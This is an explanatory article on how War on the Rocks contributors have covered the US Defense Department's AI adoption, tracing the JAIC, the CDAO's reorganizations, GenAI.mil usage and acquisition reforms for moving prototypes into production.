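# War on the Rocks on Pentagon AI Adoption: the Joint AI Center, the Chief Digital and AI Office and Acquisition Reform

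## What is War on the Rocks, and who writes in it about Pentagon AI?

War on the Rocks is an American website that publishes commentary and podcasts on defense and foreign policy. Its contributors include military officers, former officials, scholars and employees of technology and defense companies. Since 2018 they have followed the US Defense Department's attempts to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) and its repeated efforts to buy technology faster. They have covered the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the department created in June 2018, the ethical principles it adopted in February 2020, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which absorbed the JAIC in 2022. The contributors often disagree, and some have worked for the department or for companies that sell to it.

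Ryan Evans founded War on the Rocks in 2013, at first as a podcast, and runs it as chief executive and editor-in-chief. He had deployed to Helmand Province in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 as a civilian social scientist with a US Army Human Terrain Team, according to *Ryan Evans*, his World Policy Conference speaker biography. Evans (2013) wrote in *War on the Rocks Thanks Veterans* that he started the site because he had grown tired of opinion pieces about war by people who knew little of the subject, and that veterans would play a central role in it.

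Readers and small investors funded the site at first. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles public-policy organizations and their funding, lists several crowdfunding campaigns, $100,000 of seed investment in 2015, and memberships at about $50 a year from 2016. A columnist who recommended the site in BloombergQuint's *Read This If You Want to Sound Smart on National Security* praised its lack of advertising for keeping it free of conflicts of interest in a field full of powerful contractors. The column predates 2025, when a large contractor began to sponsor part of the site. Evans's biography on the site, War on the Rocks' *Ryan Evans*, also lists him as founder of Bedrock Knowledge, a software company whose market includes the armed services.

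### How the editors choose articles

War on the Rocks rejects about 95 percent of what it receives, according to its *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting*. The editors attribute most rejections to people not following the guidelines, and the most common single reason is now AI-assisted writing, which makes the rejection rate a weaker sign of quality. They most want writers with personal experience of the subject. Military service, a government career and a record of peer-reviewed publication count most, but time in a war zone with a charity or as a journalist can also qualify. Public relations firms may not pitch, nor may students and doctoral candidates who have no other relevant experience.

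Articles normally run from 800 to 2,500 words. Authors must put their argument in the first or second paragraph and link every factual statement to a source, partly so the editors can check it. The editors often send articles to specialists for review, but don't promise to. War on the Rocks says its readers range from "grunts to admirals" and include cabinet secretaries, intelligence officers, civil servants and professors. The Naval Postgraduate School, a Navy university where Evans has spoken, calls the site widely read, but neither gives a readership figure.

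The site publishes analysis and commentary under the authors' names, and the same guidelines rule out journalistic reporting. On War on the Rocks' *About* page, the editors say that they do not impose conclusions on anyone and that their contributors belong to all parties and none. They hold that fear, honor and interest drive the conduct of states, but this general outlook does not commit anyone to a view on how the Pentagon should organize its AI offices or write its contracts.

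An article on the site is therefore good evidence of what a named person argued on a given date. Its value as evidence of anything else depends on the author and the linked sources. A former official who describes how an office worked was in a position to know, but may also have a reputation to defend. A dollar figure is only as reliable as the document it links to. The editors tell authors to recommend changes as well as describe the situation, so the archive will naturally hold more proposals for reform than accounts of things going reasonably well, and the number of articles calling for change is not a good measure of the state of the department. Authors must supply a short biography, which often includes their employer, but the submission guidelines don't require them to declare a financial interest.

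### The department these authors write about

A civilian secretary heads the Defense Department, which has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since September 2025. A deputy secretary stands in for the secretary and runs much of the department's daily business. Below them, under secretaries each oversee a field such as policy, research and engineering, or acquisition and sustainment. The military services (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) recruit, train and equip the forces, while the combatant commands direct them in operations. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this split in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). Congress writes the laws that govern the department and approves its funding each year, usually in considerable detail.

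Acquisition covers everything the department does to set requirements for equipment and software and to fund, test, buy and maintain them. Signing a contract is one step. The military services hold most of the buying budgets and carry out most of the other steps.

### A commission asks for ideas

In January 2019 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, became chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress had created in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, became vice chair. Schmidt was also chairing the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders that advises the Pentagon's leaders, Doubleday (2019) reported in *Former Google CEO selected to lead National Security Commission on AI*.

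Six months later the two men turned to War on the Rocks for help. On July 18, 2019, Work and Schmidt (2019), in *In Search of Ideas*, invited its readers to write articles for the commission, and set five groups of questions:

- How would AI change war, and rivalry short of war? Was it different from earlier military technology, and what might happen if the United States failed to develop it? (Authors could answer this last part with a short story.)
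- Which AI capabilities should the federal government build, and what mix of uniformed staff, civil servants and contractors did it need?
- What research, institutions, computing infrastructure and data were necessary, and which acquisition processes had to change?
- Which international norms should the United States promote, and should it entangle its AI work with that of its adversaries or separate the two?
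- How far could the government rely on private companies, whom should it educate about AI, and how could it make military AI something that the public, users and allies trust?

The questions on data and infrastructure include ethical concerns, and the fourth group allows for restraint by agreement. Work and Schmidt wanted radical ideas, but they started from the premise that the department needed to adopt AI, and none of the questions was about whether it should do without the technology.

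They also promised, unusually for a government commission, that their staff would read every article in the series and that at least two of its contributors would speak to the commissioners in person.

RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the department, responded by holding an internal essay competition. War on the Rocks published nine entries and another site, The Strategy Bridge, published a tenth, according to RAND (2020). The essays covered subjects ranging from military deception and irregular warfare to recruiting engineers and verifying algorithms. RAND described War on the Rocks as the commission's "media partner" for the project. In February 2020, RAND still expected a few of the published authors, from inside and outside the organization, to testify.

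Some respondents criticized the questions. Brady and Perkins (2019), in *Doors of Perception*, objected that the prompts did not go far enough, and argued that the military's own culture was the greatest barrier to its use of AI. The two are fairly typical of the contributors the editors look for. Thomas Brady was a former Green Beret, congressional adviser and Defense Department civilian who had moved to a technology company in Seattle. Jim Perkins was a major in the Army Reserve who worked on national security technology in the same city. They knew the department from the inside and now worked in the industry that hoped to change it, and both facts affect how one reads their advice to hire more technologists and buy software differently.

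The call shows that the heads of a federal commission treated the site as a place to find people worth hearing. A promise that staff would read the essays is not enough to tell whether any of them changed the commission's recommendations.

Schmidt and Work returned to the site's podcast after the commission had finished. In *Oh My, AI*, released on May 12, 2021, Schmidt, Work and Evans (2021) discussed the two men's leadership of the commission and its final report, which had come out earlier that year. In the report's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, Schmidt and Work acknowledged exciting experiments and a few small AI programs, but wrote that the government was "a long way from being 'AI-ready'". They wrote that the commissioners from business were the most frustrated, because they had seen large institutions adopt AI and knew that it was possible. They called for leaders in the Pentagon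 and elsewhere who would build the technical infrastructure and connect experiments to real operations, and they set a 2025 deadline for the department and the intelligence agencies to be ready.

### Citations and careers

The Defense Innovation Board also drew on the site in 2019. Its *AI Principles*, which proposed ethical principles for the department's use of AI, stated that Russia was testing AI systems in live combat, citing in a footnote an article by Margarita Konaev and Samuel Bendett that War on the Rocks had published on July 31 of that year. The citation shows little more than that the board's staff read the site. The article supports a sentence of background about a rival power, in a study that took 15 months and drew on more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments. The board also only advises the department and does not speak for it.

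Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has both edited for the site and made policy on military AI. He became a senior editor in March 2016, reviewing and soliciting articles on military innovation and other subjects, according to War on the Rocks' *New Firepower at WOTR* (2016). He had already held a fellowship in the office of the under secretary of defense for policy. He returned to the department as the first director of its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office in April 2022, the date Allen gives in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). In July 2023 the department merged that office with another and made him its first deputy assistant secretary for force development and emerging capabilities. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia* credits him with a major role in revising Directive 3000.09,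 the department's policy on weapons with autonomous functions. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Rules of Engagement* names him as the author of the US political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which some 58 countries had endorsed by late November 2024. He was back at his university by August 2024.

He became an editor six years before he took charge of emerging-technology policy, and his posts were on the policy side of the department, which writes rules for such weapons but does not manage software purchases. Other editors had similar careers. Among the senior editors Evans appointed in November 2015, according to War on the Rocks' *Armstrong, Iyengar, and Schadlow Join the WOTR Editorial Family*, Radha Iyengar had recently left the Obama administration for RAND, and Nadia Schadlow had served on the Defense Policy Board, another advisory panel. The site selects for experience in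 government, and some of its editors will return to government.

### Cogs of War and its sponsor

On June 3, 2025, Evans launched Cogs of War, a section of the site on defense technology and the defense industry, with its own podcast and newsletter. Its partner is Booz Allen Hamilton, a large consulting and technology firm that does much of its business with the US government. In *Introducing Cogs of War*, Evans (2025) wrote that the company's support supplies the "essential resources" and that its expertise would help the partners uncover neglected topics. The sponsor may therefore have some part in suggesting subjects, but Evans wrote that War on the Rocks "retains ultimate editorial control" and that this independence mattered to Booz Allen too.

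Booz Allen has had a direct stake in the department's AI work. In May 2020 the JAIC and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's common purchasing, announced that the company had won a five-year, $800 million task order (GSA, 2020). The company was to deliver AI products for military operations, which included labeling and managing data, developing the products and moving them into systems already in use. The sum was a ceiling, reported as "up to" $800 million in *Booz Allen wins major contract to spearhead Pentagon's 'Joint Warfighting' artificial intelligence* (Doubleday, 2020). The award came five years before the sponsorship, and neither announcement connects the two.

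A year after the launch, Jonathan Panter, a former naval officer writing on the section's behalf, acknowledged in *Cogs of War Turns One* (2026) some concern that the section might promote narrow interests. He answered that it had proved independent and that Booz Allen had insisted on editorial independence. These are the publication's own assurances, so the articles are a better test. In one that Panter cites, Matt Vallone argues that a $1.5 trillion defense budget request could slow reform, because more money gives members of Congress more room to look after local interests. In another, Mark Wooters finds that start-ups cannot finance long leases on new shipyards even with fresh Pentagon money. Panter chose these examples himself, but a contractor would be unlikely to commission a warning against too large a defense budget.

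The podcast has closer ties to the sponsor. In August 2025, Evans and Booz Allen's chief executive, Horacio Rozanski, discussed the company's part in military technology in *Cogs of War* (Evans and Rozanski, 2025). In April 2026, *Why Booz Allen is Partnering With One of the World’s Most Important* (Cronin, Pippert and Evans, 2026) covered the company's new partnership with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, with one guest from each firm. The show's producers promise "no 'gotcha' questions" in War on the Rocks' *Contribute to Cogs of War*, so such episodes are best treated as a company's account of its own business.

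The written section has a wider group of contributors. The editors invite engineers, executives of old and new firms, investors, civil servants, service members and analysts, but bar public relations firms here too. Officials also use the section. In August 2026 it carried an interview with Michael Duffey, an under secretary described in the headline in War on the Rocks' *Cogs of War* as "the Pentagon's Chief Buyer".

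## Did a central AI office speed up adoption?

Nobody has shown that the department's central AI office sped up adoption overall, though it has helped to spread a few tools that the whole department can share. Most of the testimony comes from people who ran the office or now work in it. The department created the office in 2018, three years before Schmidt and Work called for leaders to build shared infrastructure. The office has held three places in the hierarchy, and officials justified each move as a way to get more done.

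Several War on the Rocks essays from 2018 to 2020 were about data, computing and above all people, and contained little about where a central AI office should sit.

### The JAIC under the chief information officer

In October 2016, the Defense Innovation Board recommended a central, well-funded organization for applied AI research, according to *JAIC*, a summary by the AI governance research group GovAI. On June 27, 2018, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed the memo creating the JAIC and placed it under the chief information officer, who oversees the department's networks and computing.

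Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (no relation) became its first director. His testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Shanahan, 2019), described an office that would put AI into use quickly and leave longer-term research to the under secretary for research and engineering. JAIC staff would lead projects on problems that several services shared. If only one service or agency had a problem, it would run the project itself, and the JAIC would help with money, tools and advice. The first shared projects included predicting faults in H-60 helicopters, speeding up searches after disasters and finding intruders on military networks. Each project was also supposed to produce data, code and standards for the next one.

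The JAIC had little power over the services. It was supposed to coordinate every AI project in the department worth more than $15 million a year, but Shanahan told the senators that it would not control how the services carried out or funded their projects. He expected the JAIC's role to grow once it had the resources, but warned that extra money and staff would not change much until the services had more people who knew how to put AI to work.

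### Data and people

A few months earlier, Horowitz and Mahoney (2018) had come to a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Military*, a review of the year's War on the Rocks articles on AI. They concluded that technical progress was probably "less than half the battle" and that militaries also needed the right people, organizations, processes and safeguards. This is an editor's reading of his contributors' views, and the contributors disagreed about pace. One group wanted the Marines to take a revolutionary approach, while another pair recommended gradual change for the Air Force. The review names the JAIC once, in a list of government bodies that would have to learn to work together.

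The most practical argument that Horowitz and Mahoney summarized was Richard Kuzma's. He wanted the department to label its data, build cloud computing and put software developers in teams with the people who would use their work, and thought these dull reforms might matter more than settling long-term strategic goals. Many AI systems learn from labeled examples, such as images with the vehicles marked. If each office labels its own data in its own way, the next project has to start again. The reforms would therefore help with whichever uses of AI the department eventually chose. This is a good argument for a central office, because no single service has much reason to prepare data for the others, but the office would need more authority than the JAIC had.

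Three essays written for the NSCAI's call for ideas addressed the shortage of people. In *From Our Foxhole*, James Long, an Army infantry captain, argued that Washington had enough ideas but too little talent (Long, 2019). He partly blamed the distance between engineers and soldiers, which kept the people who understood a problem from shaping the software meant to solve it. He proposed making junior officers and enlisted personnel product managers, who decide what a software team should build and in what order. Technology companies often give this job to people who do not write code.

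Long had tried the job himself. In 2019 he worked with a University of Southern California laboratory on a forecasting tournament about Korea, using software that combined human judgment with machine learning. Participants answered seven questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon or an intercontinental missile before July 25. Long reports that accuracy improved during the tournament and that the best forecasters used the system most. But he gives no accuracy figures, and keener participants may have both used the system more and forecast better. His account of how hard it was to write the questions is more convincing. When Donald Trump, Kim Jong-un and Moon Jae-in met at the Korean border on June 30, they settled several questions in spirit, but not under the definitions that the organizers had written in April. The pilot shows that one motivated captain could do the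 job, but not that the approach would work across the whole force. Long suggested that the JAIC or the services' own AI centers train such people and send them back to their units.

James Ryseff, a RAND analyst who had spent 13 years as a software engineer at Google, Microsoft and other companies, thought the department could attract better engineers if it stopped expecting them to stay. Ryseff (2020), in *How to (Actually) Recruit Talent for the AI Challenge*, compared Facebook, where new engineers put code into use in their first week, with national security agencies, where recruits typically wait half a year or more for a security clearance. He wanted the department to:

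- move software jobs to cities such as Seattle, where good engineers already live
- accept that many would leave within about three years, as they do at technology companies
- let volunteers from those companies work with department staff, on the model of open-source software.

Ryseff argued that most military software does ordinary back-office work and is not secret, so skeptics' objection that outsiders cannot see secret systems would not apply to it. The objection would still apply to AI for intelligence or combat, and he accepted that the most sensitive software must stay with carefully vetted employees.

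In *Make Data Science Accessible for the Pentagon*, Loeb and Moore (2020) doubted that the department could win a contest for talent. By their figures, an Army intelligence analyst earned $45,000 a year and could make $123,000 as a data scientist in a private company. They proposed reserving a small group of experts for the hardest problems. Technicians with moderate training would handle the much larger number of simple problems using automated machine learning, software that builds predictive models for people who know little mathematics. Everyone else would learn enough to notice where a model might help.

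Both authors worked for DataRobot, a company that sells such software, as they disclosed in the article. Their best example is a 26-year-old Army reservist with a degree in hotel and restaurant management who, after about a year of training, led DataRobot's work on a personnel problem for the department. The case is striking, but the vendor chose it and reports no measured result. Their advice to Congress has held up better. They wanted agencies to report how many uses for AI they had identified, how many models they had built and how many were in operation. The last figure is the most useful, because the other two can rise even if no one uses the models.

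Long saw the JAIC as a place to train people, and the other two essays do not mention it. Ryseff's proposals on office locations, clearances and careers would have required department-wide changes to personnel rules, which the head of a coordinating office could not make.

### The CDAO under the deputy secretary

On December 8, 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of a successor, the CDAO, that would report directly to her. It combined the JAIC, the chief data officer, the Defense Digital Service (a small team of technologists who handled urgent software problems) and Advana, a data platform developed in the comptroller's office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), a February 2022 memo tasked the office with leading strategy and policy on data and AI, removing barriers to their use, providing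 shared infrastructure and spreading proven tools.

The merged office also had authority over policy, research and procurement, which the department normally divides among three under secretaries, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’*. But a 2019 law required the chief data officer to keep reporting through the chief information officer, so one of the office's main figures had two superiors. The services also kept most of their own money.

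The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why DoD's New Approach to Data and Artificial Intelligence* sets out the case for the merger. The JAIC had tried to advise the department, fund research and build tools, but it was arguably too weak on both policy and technology to lead policymaking or development, and it could not make the services adopt anything. The data company Govini counted 15 separate parts of the department that had paid for AI or related work in fiscal year 2021, often without formal coordination. Joining the AI staff to the data staff would address the problem Kuzma had identified. The article also acknowledges that if later leaders cared less about AI, there would be no independent center to keep it on the agenda.

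Calls for new bodies continued after the merger. *Left of Beep* (Cole, 2021), published in War on the Rocks the day after Hicks signed her memo, called for an "Algorithmic War Group."

*Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025) offers the best evidence that the stronger office worked. Its example is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a program to help military headquarters process and act on large amounts of data. It reports that CDAO staff worked directly with operators and senior leaders, produced a basic working version in 18 months and deployed it around the world six months later. That is fast for the department. But Radha Plumb, who edited for War on the Rocks as Radha Iyengar, led the CDAO until early 2025, so this is a former chief's account of her own office's best program. It also doesn't compare the program with a similar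 one run by a service.

### The move to research and engineering

On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The CDAO (2025) said the change would speed up the use of AI throughout the department. In his memo, Feinberg promised clearer long-term funding for the main AI platforms and closer links between research and operations.

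Jack Shanahan, by then retired, saw the change as a demotion for the CDAO. When leaders take an office away from the secretary or deputy secretary, he told Breaking Defense, "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn’t a priority". He knew what it was like to work without that rank because he had run the JAIC under the chief information officer. He also noted that the memo left out the CDAO's ties to the combatant commands, which had tested and used its software. Plumb and Horowitz added that CDAO projects would now have to go through the ordinary budget process, and that the military would assume AI was still at the research stage.

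The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, is a precedent that supports their view. It once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly felt that this reduced its influence. Congress then required the unit's director to report to the secretary. The Congressional Research Service calls the CDAO's move "an effective demotion" and suggests that Congress could consider the same remedy for the CDAO or order an independent study of the different reporting lines.

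An unnamed former official told Breaking Defense that the department might reasonably rely less on a central office and make AI part of its normal business, as companies are doing, because every service now has its own AI organization. But the official was torn, because a research office seemed the wrong home for something that needed to be deployed quickly. Horowitz told the same outlet that the move could succeed if AI already had enough momentum in the services to do without a powerful central office, but he doubted that it did.

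The best division of work probably depends on the tool. A service owns its helicopters, their maintenance records and the repair budget, so it is well placed to run software that predicts faults. It has far less reason to build a chatbot that four other services also need, or to clean up their data.

Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, answered the critics in May 2026. He said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* that the move had, if anything, made AI "more prominent" and had freed his staff to work faster, for example because they no longer had to maintain a separate business office. Michael had also cut the department's list of critical technologies from 14 to six and kept AI on it. Mapes worked under Michael, so he could hardly have called the move a mistake. The savings he described are plausible but modest, and he gave no figures for how long projects took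 before and after the move. He also said that no AI tool would succeed unless the department put its "data house in order", as Kuzma had in 2018.

### Departures

The CDAO lost many experienced people in 2025:

- All 14 members of the Defense Digital Service planned to leave, 11 of them through the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer, according to WLS-AM's *Pentagon’s Defense Digital Service team resigns en masse* (2025), which relayed a Politico report.
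- A chart from the CDAO (2025) still showed a chief technology officer on February 13. Budget papers for fiscal year 2026 stated that the post "no longer exists or manages resources", DefenseScoop reported, and an official told MeriTalk that the office had eliminated the whole technology directorate as an efficiency.
- Defense One (2025) reported the loss of two leading architects and supporting staff, "nearly 60 percent of its workers". The figure may refer only to the team modernizing Advana.

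DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* described a wider exodus that included Margaret Palmieri, the office's first deputy chief. Much of this happened before the August move and followed government-wide staff cuts, so the new reporting line cannot have caused it. The departures make the effect of the move harder to judge, because the office lost much of its expertise in the same year that it began reporting to a new superior.

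The office's leadership also kept changing. Craig Martell, Plumb and Douglas Matty had each led it by December 2025, when Matty left for a missile defense program, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025). Cameron Stanley now leads it.

On November 13, 2026, the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and said existing programs would continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name follows a presidential order that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and it gives the office no new powers. Eleven days later, Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found only two officials, Stanley and Mapes, on the office's public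 leadership page. An anonymous source told her that several senior posts were vacant. Spokespeople would not say who ran the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI software for command and intelligence.

### Daily use in 2026

The office launched its most widely used product, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, after the move. Military personnel, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models on the website for sensitive but unclassified work. It began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. All the military services have made it their preferred general-purpose AI system.

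*GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports the fullest figures, which James Mazol, Michael's deputy, gave in September 2026. About 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI when the second Trump administration began. By then, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had tried GenAI.mil, and about 500,000, or one in six, used it nearly every day.

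Other official figures are hard to reconcile with these. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost the same total in early July, so either growth stopped over the summer or Mazol used an old number. Within two days of Mazol's remarks, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a senior official's much higher count. The office's history on the CDAO website records nearly 40 million prompts when GenAI.mil reached a million users. That is fewer than 40 prompts per user, which suggests that many people had tried it without making much of a habit of it.

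Even so, these figures count against the prediction that moving the CDAO would slow adoption. They don't show that the move helped, because good commercial models were available by then and a chatbot can spread without the shared data and tailored software that the JAIC's projects needed. Growth may become harder, as Stanley warned in September that the department, like industry, lacks enough computing capacity.

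In the War on the Rocks article *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Cody Nichols (2026) thinks the department is pursuing the wrong goal. He welcomes the number of users but wants commanders to direct teams of AI agents as they would subordinates, using models that their own units control. This would decentralize AI more than leaving it to the services would. His main experience with such teams is a hobby project in which dozens of agents search for underpriced computer hardware.

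In *Automating the Action Officer*, published in Cogs of War on September 10, Pentagon civilian planner Samuel Canter (2026) explains how so many people can use AI while the work stays much the same. He writes that action officers, the staff who write papers, prepare briefings and coordinate between offices, do essentially what their predecessors did in 1956. Software that could help already exists, but he thinks agencies lack shared ideas and guidance about which parts of the job to automate, and that much of the work is too ambiguous to automate entirely.

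He uses a real example, a failed plan to merge several streams of operational and intelligence reports into a new decision tool.

| Stage | What went wrong | What Canter would automate |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A departing deputy signed the order and named no contacts | Starting routine tasks and asking for missing details |
| Assignment | It went to the wrong offices and reached Canter weeks late | Most of the routing |
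| Analysis | A new idea needed original and skeptical thought | Criticism of the plan, after a person has framed the problem |
| Deliverable | It relied on infrastructure that did not exist | Drafting, and adapting talking points to a particular official |
| Implementation | Nobody had the job of overseeing it | Requests for updates and progress reports |

Canter believes that automation would have improved the assignment and the analysis but the project would still have failed, and that too much automation might have made a bad idea seem credible. He wants a person to remain responsible for every task. Canter is one insider, and he does not measure how staff spend their time. His view is compatible with Mazol's figures, since half a million people could be writing the same papers a little faster and sending them through the same offices.

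Canter also expects classified work to lag, because secret networks are cut off from others and built differently. Mazol said the department would extend the newest models to its secret and top-secret networks.

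## Why do working prototypes so often go unbought?

Working prototypes often go unbought because the office that pays for a trial seldom controls the money to buy in quantity, and the office that does has usually committed it before the trial ends. People in defense acquisition have called this gap the valley of death since the 1990s. Software must also wait for a security approval that can take more than a year. War on the Rocks contributors largely agree on these causes but differ over the remedy. Critics elsewhere add that some prototypes should be abandoned, and that buying faster can mean spending more on equipment that does not work.

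### Who pays, and when

Several government bodies pay for early work, and private investors often do too. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funds speculative science, small-business programs make competitive awards to young companies, and the Defense Innovation Unit runs trials of commercial products. Porteous (2026) explains in *Can a New Bridge Finally Save the Pentagon's Best Ideas?* that Congress provides the innovation money for exploration. Program offices hold the money for production and have to plan it years ahead. After a successful trial of something new, the program office may like the result but have no budget line for it.

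McCusker and Ferrari (2025), in *Acquisition Transformation*, give the dates for one budget. Elaine McCusker was once the department's acting comptroller, and John Ferrari directed program analysis for the Army. In November 2025 the department was finalizing its request for fiscal year 2027, which was due in Congress the following February and would pay for the military from October 2026. The request actually came out on April 3, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Budget Seeks Defense Boost, Civilian Cuts* (2026) records. Suppose that a company's new drone passed its trial in December 2025, and that the 2028 budget keeps to the normal calendar:

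| Date | Budget step | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Department finalizes the 2027 request | Trial still running |
| December 2025 | Too late to add a new purchase | Trial succeeds |
| April 2026 | 2027 request reaches Congress | Looking for a program office that will ask for money |
| Late 2026 | Department finalizes the 2028 request | Program office includes the drone |
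| February 2027 | 2028 request due in Congress | Congress may approve, cut or delete the line |
| October 2027 | Fiscal year 2028 begins | First planned production money |

The company waits 22 months even if a program office wants the drone immediately and Congress passes the budget on time. When McCusker and Ferrari wrote, the government was in the longest lapse in appropriations in its history. Program offices also start preparing their part of a budget request months before the department finalizes the full request, so two years is a fair rule of thumb.

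In the meantime the company lives on investors' money, small research awards and whatever individual units can spare. *A Blueprint for Digital Transformation at the Department of Defense* (Plumb, 2025) describes a company with many such customers. Organizations across the department used its translation app, but each bought it separately, at the last minute and for more than a bulk buyer would pay. The chief executive told Plumb that this was a poor business model because he could not plan for the demand. In November 2024 Plumb's office, the CDAO, put the app on one contract large enough for the whole department.

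A few companies win money meant for this stage. Porteous's best recent example is SpektreWorks, an Arizona start-up that copied the airframe of an Iranian attack drone. It received $30 million from the under secretary for research and engineering's program for fielding new technology quickly. About seven months after the drone's unveiling, US forces used it in the first air strikes of Operation Epic Fury, on February 28, 2026. Each drone cost $35,000. Porteous says an ordinary program of record could not have done this, and she is probably right about the speed. But Iran had already shown that the design worked, and most start-ups don't have that kind of evidence for their designs.

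### Permission to run software

Software also needs an authority to operate before it may run on a department system or exchange data with one. Plumb writes that this approval can take "months or even years", and Jacob Green, an Army acquisition officer, estimates six to 18 months. Both are insiders' estimates. Lord and Patt, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, also call the process a bottleneck and say it is mishandled.

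While software waits for approval, its makers may be unable to test it on live military data, so they can't show a program office how well it works. Even after approval, a second organization that wants the software may repeat the whole review. The department has two partial remedies. Under reciprocity, one organization accepts another's approval. Under continuous authorization, security staff keep checking the software as it changes, so an update doesn't have to restart the review. Plumb thought these policies had helped but wanted the department to turn them into a routine that any office could follow.

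### Plumb's blueprint

Plumb published her article on January 14, 2025, shortly before she left the CDAO. She named three obstacles to using AI at scale.

The department still buys most things as if they were hardware. It plans an aircraft for decades and builds toward a fairly fixed design, which suits an aircraft but not software that its makers revise every few weeks. The department created a separate purchasing route for software in 2020, but it has been hard for older programs to use. When software is embedded in a proprietary weapon, upgrading it may require changes to the hardware.

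Plumb also objected to closed networks. The F-35 and F-22 fighters each have their own data link, and even Link 16, a shared military standard, has more than 50 message formats. She compared this to needing one phone for calls, another for texts and a third for the web. A new application has to connect to each network separately, so a prototype that works with one system may be expensive to extend to others.

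The last obstacle she described was that officials consider the risk of adopting new software but tend to ignore the risk of going without it. This is understandable, because an official who approves a program that lets in an intruder will be held responsible, while nobody is held responsible when soldiers never receive a tool.

Open DAGIR, which the CDAO launched in May 2024, was Plumb's answer to the first two obstacles and part of the third. It is a set of buying rules and technical principles rather than a single product or contract. The department often buys computing infrastructure, a layer that organizes the data, and the applications that use it as a bundle from one vendor, so replacing one part means replacing everything. Under Open DAGIR, the government owns the basic infrastructure and, where it can, buys the data layer separately from the applications. Each part must work with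 the others, so the department can drop a bad application without moving its data, or change its data supplier and keep the applications. Vendors keep the rights to their intellectual property.

A new company would pitch an application, build a prototype under a small award and test it with real users on live data. If enough organizations wanted it, the CDAO would buy a license for the whole department. This process suits products like the translation app, which already had scattered customers with money, better than products nobody has budgeted for. Plumb does not say how many applications had gone from pitch to license in the initiative's first eight months.

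### The November 2025 overhaul

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already changed the rules for software in March 2025, making the software route the preferred one and a Defense Innovation Unit method called a commercial solutions opening the default. Under this method, the department describes a problem, companies propose solutions in a staged competition, and the winners build prototypes under "other transaction" agreements, which are free of many ordinary contracting rules. Dailey and Rothzeid (2025), in *The Special Sauce*, welcomed the decision to make a niche method standard.

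On November 7, 2025, Hegseth extended the changes to the rest of acquisition in a speech and three memos, which the Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform* lists. The accompanying plan, the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, puts groups of related programs under portfolio acquisition executives. They are to have direct authority over contracting, testing and engineering staff, and more freedom to trade one requirement against another. The department also promised to:

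- consider commercial products first, and accept equipment that arrives sooner even if it misses some requirements
- replace lengthy studies of alternatives with experiments and demonstrations
- score each portfolio on delivery, production and its use of commercial products
- give executives more power to move money between programs.

The power to move money matters most for a prototype that works but has no funding for its purchase. An executive with that power who saw a good trial in December could take funds from a struggling program that winter instead of waiting until October of the year after next. But Congress holds most of this power. The defense budget has thousands of separate lines, and McCusker and Ferrari consider the current $10 million and $20 million limits on moving money between them outdated. They would merge the lines into portfolios, so that one drone portfolio replaced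 dozens of lines for different models. Portfolio managers could move up to 5 percent of the money on their own authority, and more senior officials could move up to 10 percent. In return, Congress would get live data on spending and regular reports on results.

The two former budget officials warned that the overhaul could fail if the appropriations committees refused to support it. They also noted that the department had recently restricted its staff's contact with Congress, which is a poor way to gain the committees' trust. The department's own summary described the change as moving money "without congressional approval", which would not have reassured the committees either.

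The services reorganized quickly. Within a week the Army had identified six portfolio executives, according to its *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meink Lays Out New Vision for Acquisition* reports that Air Force Secretary Troy Meink later said his service had delegated about 85 percent of its contracting authority to the executives' contracting chiefs. Meink still planned to ask Congress for more authority. Delegation lets officials sign contracts sooner, but as the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out, somebody must still decide what to fund and whom to pay.

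### A fund for proven prototypes

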